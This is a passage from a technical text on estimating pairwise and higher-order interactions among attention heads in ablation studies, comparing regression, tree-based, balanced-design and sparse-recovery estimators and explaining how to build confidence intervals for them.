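The researcher runs $M$ subsets and records them in a design matrix $X$, with one row per run and one column per term. An entry is 1 if every component in the term is intact in that run, and 0 otherwise. With three components, a run that leaves A and C intact gives this row:

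| Constant | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best coefficients are those with the smallest weighted squared error. If $W$ is a diagonal matrix of weights and $y$ lists the measured outputs, they are

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top W X)^{-1} X^\top W y.$$

The weights determine which index the coefficients estimate. KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) has no interaction terms. It weights a subset with $t$ of $n$ components intact by $1/\binom{n-2}{t-1}$ and forces the prediction to be exact when all components are intact and when all are ablated. When it is fitted to all subsets, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

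Faith-Shap adds interaction terms to the same weighted regression. Its highest-order coefficients are again averages of the interaction over the states of the other components, but they give less weight to extreme states than the Shapley interaction index does. For a pair among 144 heads, the state with all the others intact has a weight of 1/3,480 in Faith-Shap and 1/143 in the Shapley interaction index. If the regression weights all subsets equally, the pair coefficients become Banzhaf interaction indices.

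Tsai and colleagues counted the model runs needed to bring the mean squared error of pairwise interaction estimates below 0.001. On film reviews of 15 words, Faith-Shap needed 887 runs, while permutation sampling needed 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. On bank marketing data with 17 features, the numbers were 894 and 10,422. They compared each estimate with the true value of its own index, so part of the difference may come from the indices rather than the estimators.

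*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives a regression for the Shapley interaction index itself. It fits the single effects first, then fits pair terms to the residuals. A pair's column contains $-\tfrac12$ when exactly one of its members is intact and 0 otherwise. Suppose the metric is 2.0 if A or B is intact and 0 if neither is. Both Shapley values are 1.0, so the single effects correctly predict 2.0 with both intact but predict only 1.0 with one intact. The pair's index is $2 - 2 - 2 + 0 = -2$, so its term adds $-\tfrac12 \times (-2) = 1.0$ when one is intact, which raises that prediction to the correct 2.0.

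Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this works for pairs. For higher orders they have a conjecture, which they checked numerically. In their tests, KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ on two tabular tasks. On film reviews it performed about as well as SVARM-IQ for pairs and better for triples. Fitting one order at a time lets errors in the single effects carry over into the pairs, and errors in the pairs into the triples.

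### How many runs a regression needs

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a regression model with all pairwise interactions has $1 + 144 + 10{,}296 = 10{,}441$ coefficients. Adding all triples brings the total to 497,785. A regression needs at least as many different runs as coefficients, because with fewer runs infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well.

Measuring every pair directly, with all other heads intact, takes exactly the same numbers of runs per prompt, so ordinary regression saves no runs. Its advantage is over other ways of averaging an interaction across the states of the other heads.

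The bare minimum of runs is not enough in practice. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each head stays intact, the best possible pair model misses the metric by a typical amount $s$, and the model has $p$ coefficients. The variance of an estimated pair interaction is then roughly $16 s^2/(M-p)$, which becomes enormous as $M$ approaches $p$. Subset reuse has a variance of about $16 d^2/M$, where $d$ is the metric's typical distance from the baseline. With $s = 0.5$ and $d = 1.5$ logits, the standard errors for 144 heads are:

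| Runs | Regression with all pairs | Subset reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | No unique solution | 0.085 |
| 11,000 | 0.085 | 0.057 |
| 20,000 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| 50,000 | 0.010 | 0.027 |

Kim and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they compared six estimators on models with 8, 11 and 14 input features, for which pair regressions have 37, 67 and 106 coefficients. The regression had large errors with few runs, but the lowest mean error of the six estimators with the most runs tested (128 for the 8-feature models and 1,024 for the others).

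For triples, computation is a second limit, because the matrix $X^\top W X$ would have about 250 billion entries and take up two terabytes in double precision.

### The leverage-score guarantee

Some subsets influence a regression more than others. A subset's leverage score measures how strongly its run can pull the fitted model towards itself, and sampling subsets in proportion to these scores gives a guarantee on the quality of the fit. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, state it for regressions with any chosen set of interaction terms. Let $d'$ be the number of single and interaction terms, $\mu$ the Shapley weights, $\hat v$ the model fitted to the sample, and $v^*$ the best model with the same terms, fitted to all subsets. With

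$$m = O\!\left(d' \log\frac{d'}{\delta} + \frac{d'}{\epsilon\delta}\right)$$

sampled subsets, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sum_{T} \mu(T)\,\big(v(T) - \hat v(T)\big)^2 \;\le\; (1+\epsilon) \sum_{T} \mu(T)\,\big(v(T) - v^*(T)\big)^2.$$

This limits the total weighted error of the model's predictions over all subsets, relative to the best fit that those terms allow. If even the best pair model predicts badly, the guarantee ensures only that the fitted model is not much worse.

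The guarantee also doesn't directly limit the error of any one interaction. Under a guarantee of the same form with equal weights, if the best pair model has a mean squared error of 1.0 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the fitted model's error could be 0.1 higher. That extra error could all fall on a single pair, whose estimated interaction would then be wrong by $4\sqrt{0.1} \approx 1.26$ logits.

The number of runs is also discouragingly large. For all pairs among 144 heads, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression in brackets is about 2.2 million, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant.

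For a model with only single effects, sampling by leverage means drawing the number of intact components uniformly and then drawing which ones. No closed formula for the leverage scores is known once the model includes interaction terms. In the *PolySHAP* experiments, the scores changed little with the order of the model, so the paper recommends the single-effect rule for all orders.

### Omitted triples

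A pair model has no terms for triples, so their effects show up in other coefficients. Take the earlier example of three components, any one of which is enough to keep the metric at 3.0, so that every pair interaction in the intact network is zero. Fitting a pair model to all eight subsets with equal weights gives

$$\hat v(T) = 0.375 + 2.25\,(\text{number intact}) - 1.5\,(\text{number of intact pairs}).$$

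This fits quite well, with an error of only 0.375 on every subset. But each pair now has an interaction of $-1.5$, which looks like strong backup between two components. The $-1.5$ is the average of 0 when the third component is intact and $-3.0$ when it is ablated, so it is the correct Banzhaf index but misdescribes the working network.

A formula that Tsai and colleagues derived shows how much a pair coefficient absorbs. In the notation for ablations, where $I$ is an interaction with all other components intact, it becomes

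$$-\beta_{AB} = I(AB) + \tfrac12 \sum_{C} I(ABC) + \tfrac14 \sum_{C,D} I(ABCD) + \dots$$

The sums run over all the remaining components. In the example, $I(AB) = 0$ and $I(ABC) = 3.0$, so the coefficient has a size of 1.5.

In a large network, many small terms can add up. A pair among 144 heads belongs to 142 triples. If each triple had an interaction of only 0.01 logits with the same sign, the pair's coefficient would shift by 0.71 logits. With random signs, the typical shift would be 0.06 logits. Adding more runs does not remove this truncation bias.

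Ablating fewer heads per run reduces the bias. If each head is ablated with probability $q$ and the regression weights all runs equally, the pair coefficient absorbs a fraction $q$ of each triple instead of half. With $q = 0.05$, each run ablates about seven heads, and the shift falls from 0.71 to 0.07. However, both heads in a given pair are ablated in only one run out of 400. For the same unexplained error per run, the pair estimate has about 28 times the variance it has with coin tosses.

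### Fitting trees instead of listing every pair

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues released in May 2026, fits decision trees to the sampled runs instead of estimating a separate coefficient for every group. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly and optionally corrects the result.

In the first step, the researcher samples subsets of components and trains XGBoost, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the metric based on which components are intact. Suppose one tree predicts 3.0 whenever A is intact. If A is ablated, it predicts 3.0 when B is intact and 0.5 when B is ablated too.

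The second step uses the fact that each final branch, or leaf, of a tree applies only when certain components are intact and certain others are ablated. A closed formula gives the interaction for such a yes-or-no rule, and adding these up over the leaves gives the interaction for the whole tree. In the example, the first leaf doesn't involve B, so it contributes nothing to the interaction of A and B. The other two contribute $-3.0$ and $+0.5$, for a total of $-2.5$. Calculating the interaction directly gives the same result: $3.0 - 3.0 - 3.0 + 0.5 = -2.5$.

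A group has an interaction in a tree only if all its members appear on the same path from the root to a leaf. A tree with six levels of splits has at most 64 leaves and 15 pairs on each path, so at most 960 of the 10,296 head pairs can have an interaction in it. Calculating the interactions takes time proportional to the size of the tree. ProxySPEX, an earlier method that also fits trees, takes time that grows exponentially with their depth.

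The third step corrects for what the trees missed. The researcher subtracts their predictions from the measured outputs, estimates the interactions in this remainder by subset reuse, and adds them to the trees' interactions:

$$\hat I(S) = I_{\text{trees}}(S) + \hat I_{\text{reuse}}(S;\; v - \hat v_{\text{trees}}).$$

With the correction, the estimate is exact once every subset has been run. Without it, any systematic error in the trees remains.

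The correction reliably improves estimates of single effects but can worsen higher-order ones, because the variance of subset reuse grows quickly with the order. Suppose the trees' predictions of the metric are typically off by 0.3 logits with 144 heads. By the variance factors given earlier, correcting with 10,000 subsets adds a standard error of about 0.01 to a single head's effect, 0.05 to a pair and 0.32 to a triple. For three heads, the correction would be worthwhile only if the interaction were unusually strong.

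This calculation assumes that the remainder is independent of the sampled subsets, but Thies and colleagues use the same runs to fit the trees and to correct them. Reusing the runs worked better in their tests, even though their variance theorem no longer strictly applies. Their rule of thumb is to correct only when there are fewer than 30 components or far more than $n^{k-1}$ runs. In their medium-sized problems, the second condition meant more than 10,000 runs. For the triples of 144 heads, it would mean far more than 20,736.

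The ProxySHAP benchmark covers 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs, and images paired with text. ProxySHAP had lower errors, often by several powers of ten, than the previous best methods, which were ProxySPEX for small numbers of runs and KernelSHAP-IQ for large numbers. A regression with explicit interaction terms sometimes matched or outperformed the tree models, but became impractical with many features or high-order interactions.

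The components in these tests were mostly input features, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to attention heads. In many of the tabular tasks, the model under study was made of boosted trees, which may favour a method that fits trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the advantage persisted for transformers, graph networks and other models not built from trees.

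True values are also hard to obtain for large problems. The benchmark evaluated every subset only for problems with up to 25 components. The problems for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had 60 to 72 components and no known true values, so the comparison used indirect measures of how well the interactions predicted the model's behaviour. ProxySHAP again did best, and the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

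### Cancelling main effects by design

Main effects are often much larger than interactions, so mixing even a small part of a main effect into a pair estimate can distort it. To prevent this, the researcher runs each subset along with its reversal, in which the intact components are ablated and the ablated ones are intact.

With $\pm 1$ coding, the estimated interaction coefficient for A and B is the average over runs of the output times the product of their codes. Reversal flips every code, so this product stays the same, but the main effect of any component C changes sign. If C adds 0.8 to the output in one run, it subtracts 0.8 in the reversed run, and the two contributions cancel exactly. Triples and all other odd-order terms also cancel, because the product of an odd number of codes changes sign.

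Reversal also keeps pair interactions from distorting estimates of main effects. *PolySHAP* proves that when KernelSHAP samples subsets together with their reversals, it gives exactly the same Shapley values as a regression that includes all pair terms, if there are enough runs to fit that larger model. Researchers had long known that this sampling made KernelSHAP more accurate, but had explained why only in special cases.

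CUBE, the method of Kim and colleagues, combines reversal with a balanced design, in which each component is intact in half of the runs and the codes of any two components are uncorrelated. What remains is aliasing, where two effects produce the same pattern across all the chosen runs. Take four heads and the eight runs that leave an even number of them intact:

| Heads intact | Product of codes, A and B | Product of codes, C and D |
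|---|---|---|
| None | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| A, B, C, D | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| A, B | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| C, D | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| A, C | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| B, D | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| A, D | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| B, C | $-1$ | $-1$ |

The last two columns are identical, so these runs measure only the sum of the two interactions. If A and B back each other up with an interaction of $-1.2$ and C and D don't interact, both pairs get an estimate of $-1.2$. If the true values are $-1.2$ and $+1.2$, both estimates are zero. More prompts would not help, because each one would still give only the sum.

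CUBE assigns the patterns at random, so the effects that get mixed are also random. It also reverses the coding of each component at random, which makes contamination equally likely to raise or lower an estimate. The estimates are therefore right on average over many designs, but those from a single design can be badly wrong.

With $B$ runs, the mean squared error of a pair's coefficient is at most

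$$\frac{2}{B-6}\, V,$$

where $V$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of the even-order terms that can still contaminate the estimate. For some functions the error reaches this bound. The 2 is the price of reversal, since a run and its reversal give the same information about even-order terms, so $B$ runs count as only $B/2$. Kim and colleagues also prove that no other balanced design with reversal and equal weights has a noticeably better worst case, as long as $B$ is large but far below the number of possible subsets.

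### CUBE with 144 heads

In CUBE, the number of runs, $B$, must be a power of two and more than twice the number of components. For 144 heads, the smallest design has 512 runs, about a twentieth of the 10,441 runs that an exhaustive search over pairs needs. The error factor is then $2/506$, or $1/253$. Converting the coefficient to a difference of differences multiplies the error by four, so the typical error of a pair interaction is at most $4\sqrt{V/253} \approx 0.25\sqrt{V}$ logits.

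Whether this is good enough depends on $V$. Each pair shares no head with 10,011 other pairs and is aliased with each of them with probability $1/253$, so its estimate mixes its own interaction with those of about 40 others. If all these interactions have similar sizes and random signs, the error is typically $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ times the size of the interaction being estimated. So 512 runs are enough for all 10,296 pairs only if the surviving even-order terms are small. Just reducing the error from other pairs to the size of a typical interaction would take 32,768 runs, three times as many as the exhaustive search.

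Interacting pairs are much easier to identify if there are only a few of them. Suppose that 20 pairs have strong interactions and all other even-order terms are zero. The first design would show the 20 real pairs along with about 760 false ones. About 56 of those false pairs would show up again in a second design with new random patterns, and about four would be left after a third. The three designs take 1,536 runs in total. These estimates assume that measurement noise is negligible and that strong interactions seldom cancel each other.

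Estimates with the same average error can also differ in how often they have the wrong sign. Kim and colleagues constructed two functions of 12 features in which the pair of interest had a coefficient of 0.8. In the first function, one other pair had a coefficient of 1.0. In the second, 45 other pairs had coefficients whose squares summed to 1.0. With 64 runs, the mean squared error was $1/29$ for both functions. For the first function, the estimate was usually exact but had the wrong sign in one design out of 58. For the second, errors were more frequent but never large enough to change the sign.

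In the comparison of six estimators, CUBE generally had lower errors than SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and a simpler method with random reversal pairs. ProxySPEX did better than CUBE at several of the smallest budgets, and regression did better at the largest. Regression has an advantage when the runs contain enough information to tell effects apart, because it estimates all of them together. CUBE calculates each contrast separately, so it cannot use one pair's estimate to correct another's.

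### Recovering a few interactions from few runs

Sparse-recovery methods need fewer runs because they assume that only a few interactions matter. Erramilli tested this assumption on an artificial system where it was true by construction. The system had 64 components and 2,016 possible pairs. Only four effects were nonzero: two main effects, one interaction between components with no individual effects, and one interaction that imitated redundancy.

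Each measurement changed several components at once and recorded the total response. The regression had 2,080 columns, one for each component and one for each pair. To fit it with fewer measurements than columns, Erramilli used orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm finds the column that best matches the part of the data not yet explained, adds it to the model, refits the coefficients of all the columns chosen so far, and repeats.

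With 256 measurements and little noise, it recovered the interacting pairs and predicted new interventions almost perfectly. Every method without pair terms explained less than half of the variance on new interventions, and more data could not have helped them. Erramilli then reduced the number of measurements and found that 64 for small interventions and 72 for larger ones were enough to find at least 99 percent of the true pairs and explain at least 95 percent of the variance. Testing each pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements.

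A variant that used second derivatives needed only 12 to 24 derivative calculations, plus one for the main effects. This relied on the artificial response being exactly quadratic, so that its curvature at one point determined the effect of a large intervention. A transformer's response may not be quadratic.

As noise increased, the coefficient estimates became inaccurate before the algorithm stopped finding the right pairs. With 96 measurements and the smaller interventions, both the pairs and the predictions remained accurate up to a noise standard deviation of 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.05, the algorithm still found the right pairs, but its coefficients were too inaccurate to predict new interventions. With the larger interventions, the predictions remained accurate up to 0.05 and the pairs up to 0.2. Researchers who only need a list of candidate pairs can therefore tolerate four or five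 times as much noise as those who need the strengths of the interactions.

Erramilli also tested aliasing by giving an irrelevant component the same pattern of interventions as a real one during fitting, which made their effects indistinguishable in the data. Checking the fitted models against new interventions, in which the two patterns differed, removed the irrelevant component. Erramilli leaves a harder test, aliasing a false pair with a true pair, for later work. In practice, pairs are more likely to be aliased than single components, because a design that separates 64 components well may still have nearly identical columns among their 2,016 pairs.

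The first of the two language-model cases returned to the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. It covered three groups of heads: the three main name-copying heads, eight backups, and two heads that work against the right answer. Erramilli ablated 239 different subsets of these 13 heads on 256 pairs of names and tested how well several models predicted subsets left out of the fitting. The basic model allowed each group its own effect for any number of ablated heads. The others added products of the shares ablated in two groups:

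| Added interaction | Mean absolute error, logits | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 75% |
| Main heads and backups | 0.377 | 77% |
| Main heads and opposing heads | 0.259 | 89% |
| Backups and opposing heads | 0.386 | 75% |
| All three | 0.236 | 91% |

Adding an interaction term between main heads and backups barely improved the predictions, even though ablating both groups completely reveals strong backup. Few of the sampled subsets came close to removing both groups, so the interaction was small in most of the data. A researcher who looked only at average prediction error could wrongly conclude that backup hardly matters in this circuit.

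The other case used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured how strongly it leaned towards refusing a request. The interventions pushed its activations along eight directions, one in each of eight layers. An additive model explained 98.3 percent of the variance on new interventions and prompts. Adding all 28 pairwise products of the directions raised this to 98.4 percent but increased the mean absolute error by 0.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a 3.6 percent increase to a 5.7 percent decrease. Erramilli therefore kept the additive model but noted that the data don't rule out a modest benefit from interactions.

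Neither case tested sparse recovery at the scale of the artificial system. One had only three products and the other only 28, so ordinary regression had more than enough measurements to fit every term.

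## Confidence intervals for permutation and regression estimates

Sampled estimates of Shapley and Banzhaf indices vary with the subsets and prompts sampled, and a confidence interval formula that accounts for one source of error can miss the other entirely. The examples below keep the game-theoretic sign convention, so a pair of components in which one backs up the other has a negative interaction.

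### Intervals from random orders

The permutation estimator restores components in random orders and records a difference for a pair whenever its two members are adjacent. On a single prompt, these differences are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is the pair's Shapley interaction index. The ordinary confidence interval for a mean therefore applies.

Suppose 1,000 random orders of 144 heads produce 12 differences for one pair, in logits:

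$$-0.9,\ -0.2,\ 0.1,\ -0.6,\ -0.4,\ 0.0,\ -1.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5,\ 0.2,\ -0.7,\ -0.4.$$

The 12 draws have a mean of $-0.40$ and a standard deviation of 0.39, so the standard error is $0.39/\sqrt{12} = 0.11$. Because the standard deviation is uncertain with so few draws, we use the t distribution's multiplier of 2.20 instead of the normal distribution's 1.96. The 95 percent interval runs from $-0.65$ to $-0.15$.

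The number of differences is also random. Each order has a 1 in 72 chance of updating the pair, so 1,000 orders give 13.9 updates on average. A pair's count is unrelated to the size of its differences, so the researcher can treat the 12 as fixed and divide by 12. Dividing the same total by the expected 13.9 would give $-0.35$. For an index of $-0.4$, dividing by the expected count adds a typical error of about 0.11, as large as the standard error above.

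Researchers often run each order in reverse as well. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that the resulting estimates for single components are approximately normal in large samples, and that one order and its reversal give the exact Shapley values if the network has no interactions above order 2. By similar algebra, the pair indices are exact if it has none above order 3. In that case, the two differences for a pair may both be wrong, but their average is exact. To compute an interval, an order and its reversal must therefore count as one draw, with the standard deviation taken over the averages of the two differences. Counting them as two independent draws would give a nonzero standard error even when the estimate is exact.

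### Few updates and rare states

After 1,000 orders, about 19 of the 10,296 head pairs will have fewer than five updates. With four updates the t multiplier is 3.18, and even an interval that wide is reliable only if the differences are roughly normal.

The differences for many pairs may be far from normally distributed, because the pairs interact only in certain states of the other heads. Suppose a pair's difference is $-3.0$ in 5 percent of the sampled states and zero in the rest, so its index is $-0.15$. With 14 updates, there is a 49 percent chance that every difference is zero. The estimated standard deviation is then also zero, and the interval contains only zero. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling fourteen zeros gives only zeros. Overall, the nominal 95 percent interval contains the true index only 51 percent of the time. With 100 updates it does so 88 percent of the time,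 but reaching an average of 100 updates per pair takes about 2.1 million runs on one prompt.

Some bounds avoid the normal approximation. For subset reuse, Fumagalli and colleagues apply Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and for interactions of any order. At 95 percent confidence, it replaces 1.96 standard errors with 4.5. However, it requires the true variance, and in the example the estimated variance is inaccurate. If researchers know how large the metric can get, they can use the largest possible variance instead, but this usually gives a very wide interval.

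*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) proves a sharper bound on the combined error of all single-component values, but not of interactions. At 95 percent confidence, the bound is 3.8 times the worst-case root-mean-square error, compared with 4.5 times for Chebyshev's. At 99.9 percent, the multipliers are 5.5 and 31.6.

### Why ordinary regression errors are wrong

The usual formula that statistics software uses for a regression coefficient's standard error assumes that each output equals the regression's prediction plus random noise, with the same variance in every run. An ablation regression on a single prompt has almost no such noise. Its residuals, the gaps between the measured and fitted outputs, consist of interactions that the regression leaves out, so they are the same each time the researcher reruns the prompt with the same components ablated.

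In the earlier example, any one of the three components is enough for the task. The pair model fitted to all eight subsets gives the exact Banzhaf indices, but its prediction for every subset is off by 0.375. The software would report a standard error of 1.5, although the sampling error is zero because no subset is missing.

When the researcher runs only some of the subsets, the uncertainty comes from which ones were drawn. Weights make this uncertainty harder to estimate, because most software treats a high weight as a sign that a run was precise, whereas a Shapley weight sets how much a subset counts towards the index. Suppose a regression fits only a constant to 100 runs. Ninety runs have weight 1 and residuals of size 0.2, and ten have weight 9 and residuals of size 1.0. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.07, but the correct value is about 0.16 because the heavily weighted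 runs are also the ones that the model fits worst.

The correct formula follows from asking how far each run moves the estimate. If run $i$ has row $x_i$ in the design matrix, weight $w_i$ and residual $e_i$, it shifts the coefficients by approximately $(X^\top W X)^{-1} x_i w_i e_i$. Adding up the squares of these shifts over independent runs gives

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat\beta) = (X^\top W X)^{-1} \left[\sum_i w_i^2 e_i^2\, x_i x_i^\top\right] (X^\top W X)^{-1}.$$

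Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because its two outer matrices are identical. It applies the delta method, which approximates a complicated estimate by a sum of small contributions.

When pair coefficients are fitted without weights to subsets that include each component independently with probability 1/2, the sandwich and usual standard errors agree in large samples. This is because every product of $\pm 1$ codes has a square of 1, which gives every run equal weight. The two can differ in Shapley regressions, where this argument does not hold.

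As with reversed orders, a run on a subset and its reversal are not independent, so the researcher has to add their two shifts before squaring. Omitted fourth-order interactions shift a pair coefficient in the same direction in both runs, so counting the runs separately makes the standard error too small by a factor of up to $\sqrt{2}$. The shifts from omitted triples have opposite signs and cancel, so the same mistake makes the standard error too large.

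The sandwich estimator also understates standard errors when a model has nearly as many coefficients as runs, because the fit follows the data too closely and shrinks the residuals. With the 10,441 coefficients for all pairs of 144 heads and 20,000 coin-toss subsets, the plain sandwich standard errors would be about 31 percent too small, and a nominal 95 percent interval would cover the true value about 82 percent of the time. Dividing each squared residual by one minus the run's leverage score corrects most of this.

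### From KernelSHAP to a general formula

KernelSHAP, the regression for single-component Shapley values, originally had no measure of uncertainty. Covert and Lee (2020) explained in *Improving KernelSHAP* why this uncertainty was hard to estimate. KernelSHAP multiplies the inverse of a matrix of how often components were intact together by a vector that depends on the outputs. Both the matrix and the vector are computed from the same random subsets, so their errors interact.

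Covert and Lee first removed the difficulty by replacing the sampled matrix with its exact expected value, which they could calculate in advance. The resulting estimator is unbiased, and the central limit theorem gives its variance directly. But on four datasets, it needed 24 to 1,269 times as many samples as the original KernelSHAP to reach the same error.

For the original version, they proposed computing several independent estimates from small batches of $m$ subsets and multiplying the variance of these estimates by $m/n$ to get the variance of the estimate from all $n$ subsets. This assumes that the variance is proportional to $1/n$, which held in their experiments but which they could not prove.

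The batch method is unreliable in practice. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, split 1,000 subsets into 20 batches and sometimes got very inaccurate variance estimates. Larger batches would have made each fit more stable but left fewer estimates to compare. The variance estimates from a bootstrap over subsets and from a least-squares formula roughly agreed.

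Their least-squares formula covers only the noise in the measured outputs, which they estimated from ten random inputs per subset. An estimator that is right on average can still vary a lot from one draw of subsets to the next, so KernelSHAP's small bias does not support their argument that the choice of subsets adds little uncertainty. On a single prompt with repeatable outputs, the formula would give a standard error of zero.

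Both resampling methods need many more runs when the regression includes interactions. For all pairs of 144 heads, each batch needs at least 10,441 runs, so 20 batches need more than 200,000. If 200,000 runs are split into batches of 20,000, multiplying by $m/n$ also makes the intervals about 40 percent too wide, because a regression so close to its minimum number of runs is disproportionately noisy. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the original runs, so the researcher needs more than 16,500 runs for a typical resample to have a unique solution.

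Mayer and Wüthrich settled the open question in 2025 by proving that the original KernelSHAP estimate is approximately normal in large samples and that its variance falls as $1/n$, with a constant given by the sandwich formula. They proved the same for sampling with reversals. In a game with four players, they repeated the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, and the spread of the estimates matched the formula at every size, the smallest being 256 subsets. Their proof that reversals reduce the variance counts a subset and its reversal as one draw, although the pair requires twice as many runs as a single subset.

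In May 2026, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, showed that subset reuse, stratified averages and regression all have the same leading error term. For a sampled subset $T$, let $\gamma(T)$ be its signed weight in the index divided by the chance of drawing it, and let $h(T)$ be the part of the metric that the estimator already accounts for. With $M$ subsets,

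$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\text{SD}\big[\gamma(T)\,\{v(T) - h(T)\}\big]}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

For plain subset reuse, $h$ is zero. Stratification in effect subtracts an average within each stratum, and regression subtracts its best-fitting model. Covert and Lee's unbiased estimator did so badly because it is a form of subset reuse, with $h = 0$.

The formula leaves out a remainder that shrinks faster than the leading term. Liu and colleagues bound this remainder for realistic numbers of runs. Their sufficient number of runs grows as $n\log^2 n$ for one stratified estimator and $n\log^4 n$ for KernelSHAP. For 144 components, these are roughly 3,600 and 88,000, before multiplying by unknown constants. For stratified estimators, part of the remainder comes from strata with no runs, and a standard error computed from the observed strata cannot include this part.

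The published proofs cover interactions unevenly:

| Estimator | Single components | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | Normal in large samples, also with reversals (Mayer and Wüthrich) | The same argument applies, given the number of updates |
| Subset reuse | An average of independent terms | Proved for every order (Fumagalli and colleagues), with the variance from Thies and colleagues |
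| Regression with very many runs | Sandwich formula proved for KernelSHAP (Mayer and Wüthrich) | Standard regression theory covers a fixed list of terms fitted together |
| Regression with a limited number of runs | Bounds on the remainder (Liu and colleagues) | No bound worked out |

The last gap matters most for ablation studies, where the number of coefficients is often close to the number of runs. For methods that fit in stages, intervals also need to account for error from earlier stages. KernelSHAP-IQ fits single effects before pairs, so a sandwich variance estimate for the second stage alone omits error from the first. Bootstrapping the entire procedure includes this error.

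### Prompt error and subset error together

All the intervals so far describe one prompt. The 2020 paper *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* instead uses a formula that sums over every subset of predictors, so its intervals cover only the error from sampling the data. A study of attention heads that samples both prompts and subsets has to combine the errors from both.

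Let a draw be one random state of the other components, together with the runs that give the pair's difference in that state. Suppose the researcher takes $m$ draws on each of $n$ prompts. Let $V$ be the variance of the true index between prompts, and $W$ the average variance of the draws on one prompt. If every prompt gets new draws, the variance has the same form as it did for random replacement activations:

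$$\text{Var}[\hat I] = \frac{V}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}.$$

No number of subsets can reduce the first term.

Reusing the same $m$ states on all prompts changes the second term. Some states give a large difference on almost every prompt. Let $B$ be the variance due to such shared effects and $C$ the variance specific to a combination of prompt and state, so that $W = B + C$. Averaging over prompts reduces $C$ but leaves $B$ untouched:

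$$\text{Var}[\hat I] = \frac{V}{n} + \frac{B}{m} + \frac{C}{nm}.$$

Now more prompts can't remove the error either. As $n$ grows, the estimate settles on the average over the $m$ chosen states. The table shows the standard errors for 10,000 draws in total, with $V = 0.25$, $B = 0.80$ and $C = 0.20$:

| Prompts | Draws per prompt | New states for every prompt | Same states for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
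| 10 | 1,000 | 0.158 | 0.161 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.894 |

With new states, the best design takes one draw per prompt. Covert and Lee recommend this for explaining a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, pairing each random subset with one random input. In their tests, estimators that averaged over the dataset for every subset converged too slowly.

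Using new states also makes the interval simple to calculate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-prompt estimates divided by $\sqrt{n}$. It accounts for both sources of error, because both make the estimates vary from prompt to prompt.

With reused states, the same calculation omits $B$. For 1,000 prompts and 10 states, it gives a standard error of 0.016 when the true one is 0.283. To include $B$, the researcher also averages each state's difference over all prompts, calculates a second standard error from the spread of these averages, and adds the squares of the two standard errors. This counts $C/(nm)$ twice, but that term is usually negligible. Ten states give only a rough estimate of $B$, so the t multiplier rises to 2.26.

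The same logic applies to regression. If all prompts share the same subsets, fitting the metric averaged over prompts gives the same coefficients as fitting each prompt separately and averaging the results. The sandwich formula on the averaged metric measures the subset error, and the spread of the separate fits measures the prompt error. If prompts have different subsets, the researcher can fit all the runs at once, add up the shifts from each prompt's runs, and square each total.

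Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, replace a slow engineering simulation with a fast statistical approximation. Their intervals combine the error of that approximation with the sampling error, which they estimate by bootstrapping. ProxySHAP's fitted trees approximate a network in the same way, so an interval that ignores their error would be too narrow.

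### Resampling whole prompts

A clustered bootstrap gives an interval without a separate formula for each estimator:

1. Draw as many prompts as the study used, with replacement.
2. For each drawn prompt, take all its runs together: intact, singly ablated and jointly ablated. A prompt drawn twice contributes all its runs twice.
3. Recompute the complete estimate, including any regression.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

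Keeping each prompt's runs together in the bootstrap preserves the pairing that cancels differences in prompt difficulty. If each prompt has its own random subsets, resampling prompts also resamples the subsets, so the bootstrap covers the error from sampling both. If all prompts share the same subsets, the researcher must resample the subsets as well.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use this method in a patching study of Pythia-410M. Each prompt contains 200 letters, a mixture of Bs and Cs, and the model has to choose between the words "various" and "successful". They measure how the logit difference changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150, and how much of that change disappears when they ablate a set of heads.

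The study resamples matched pairs of prompts, one with few Bs and one with many. In each of 1,000 rounds, it uses the same resampled pairs for the intact, ablated and patched runs. In a second task, which asks the model about short reports, it keeps two opposite questions about the same reports in one cluster.

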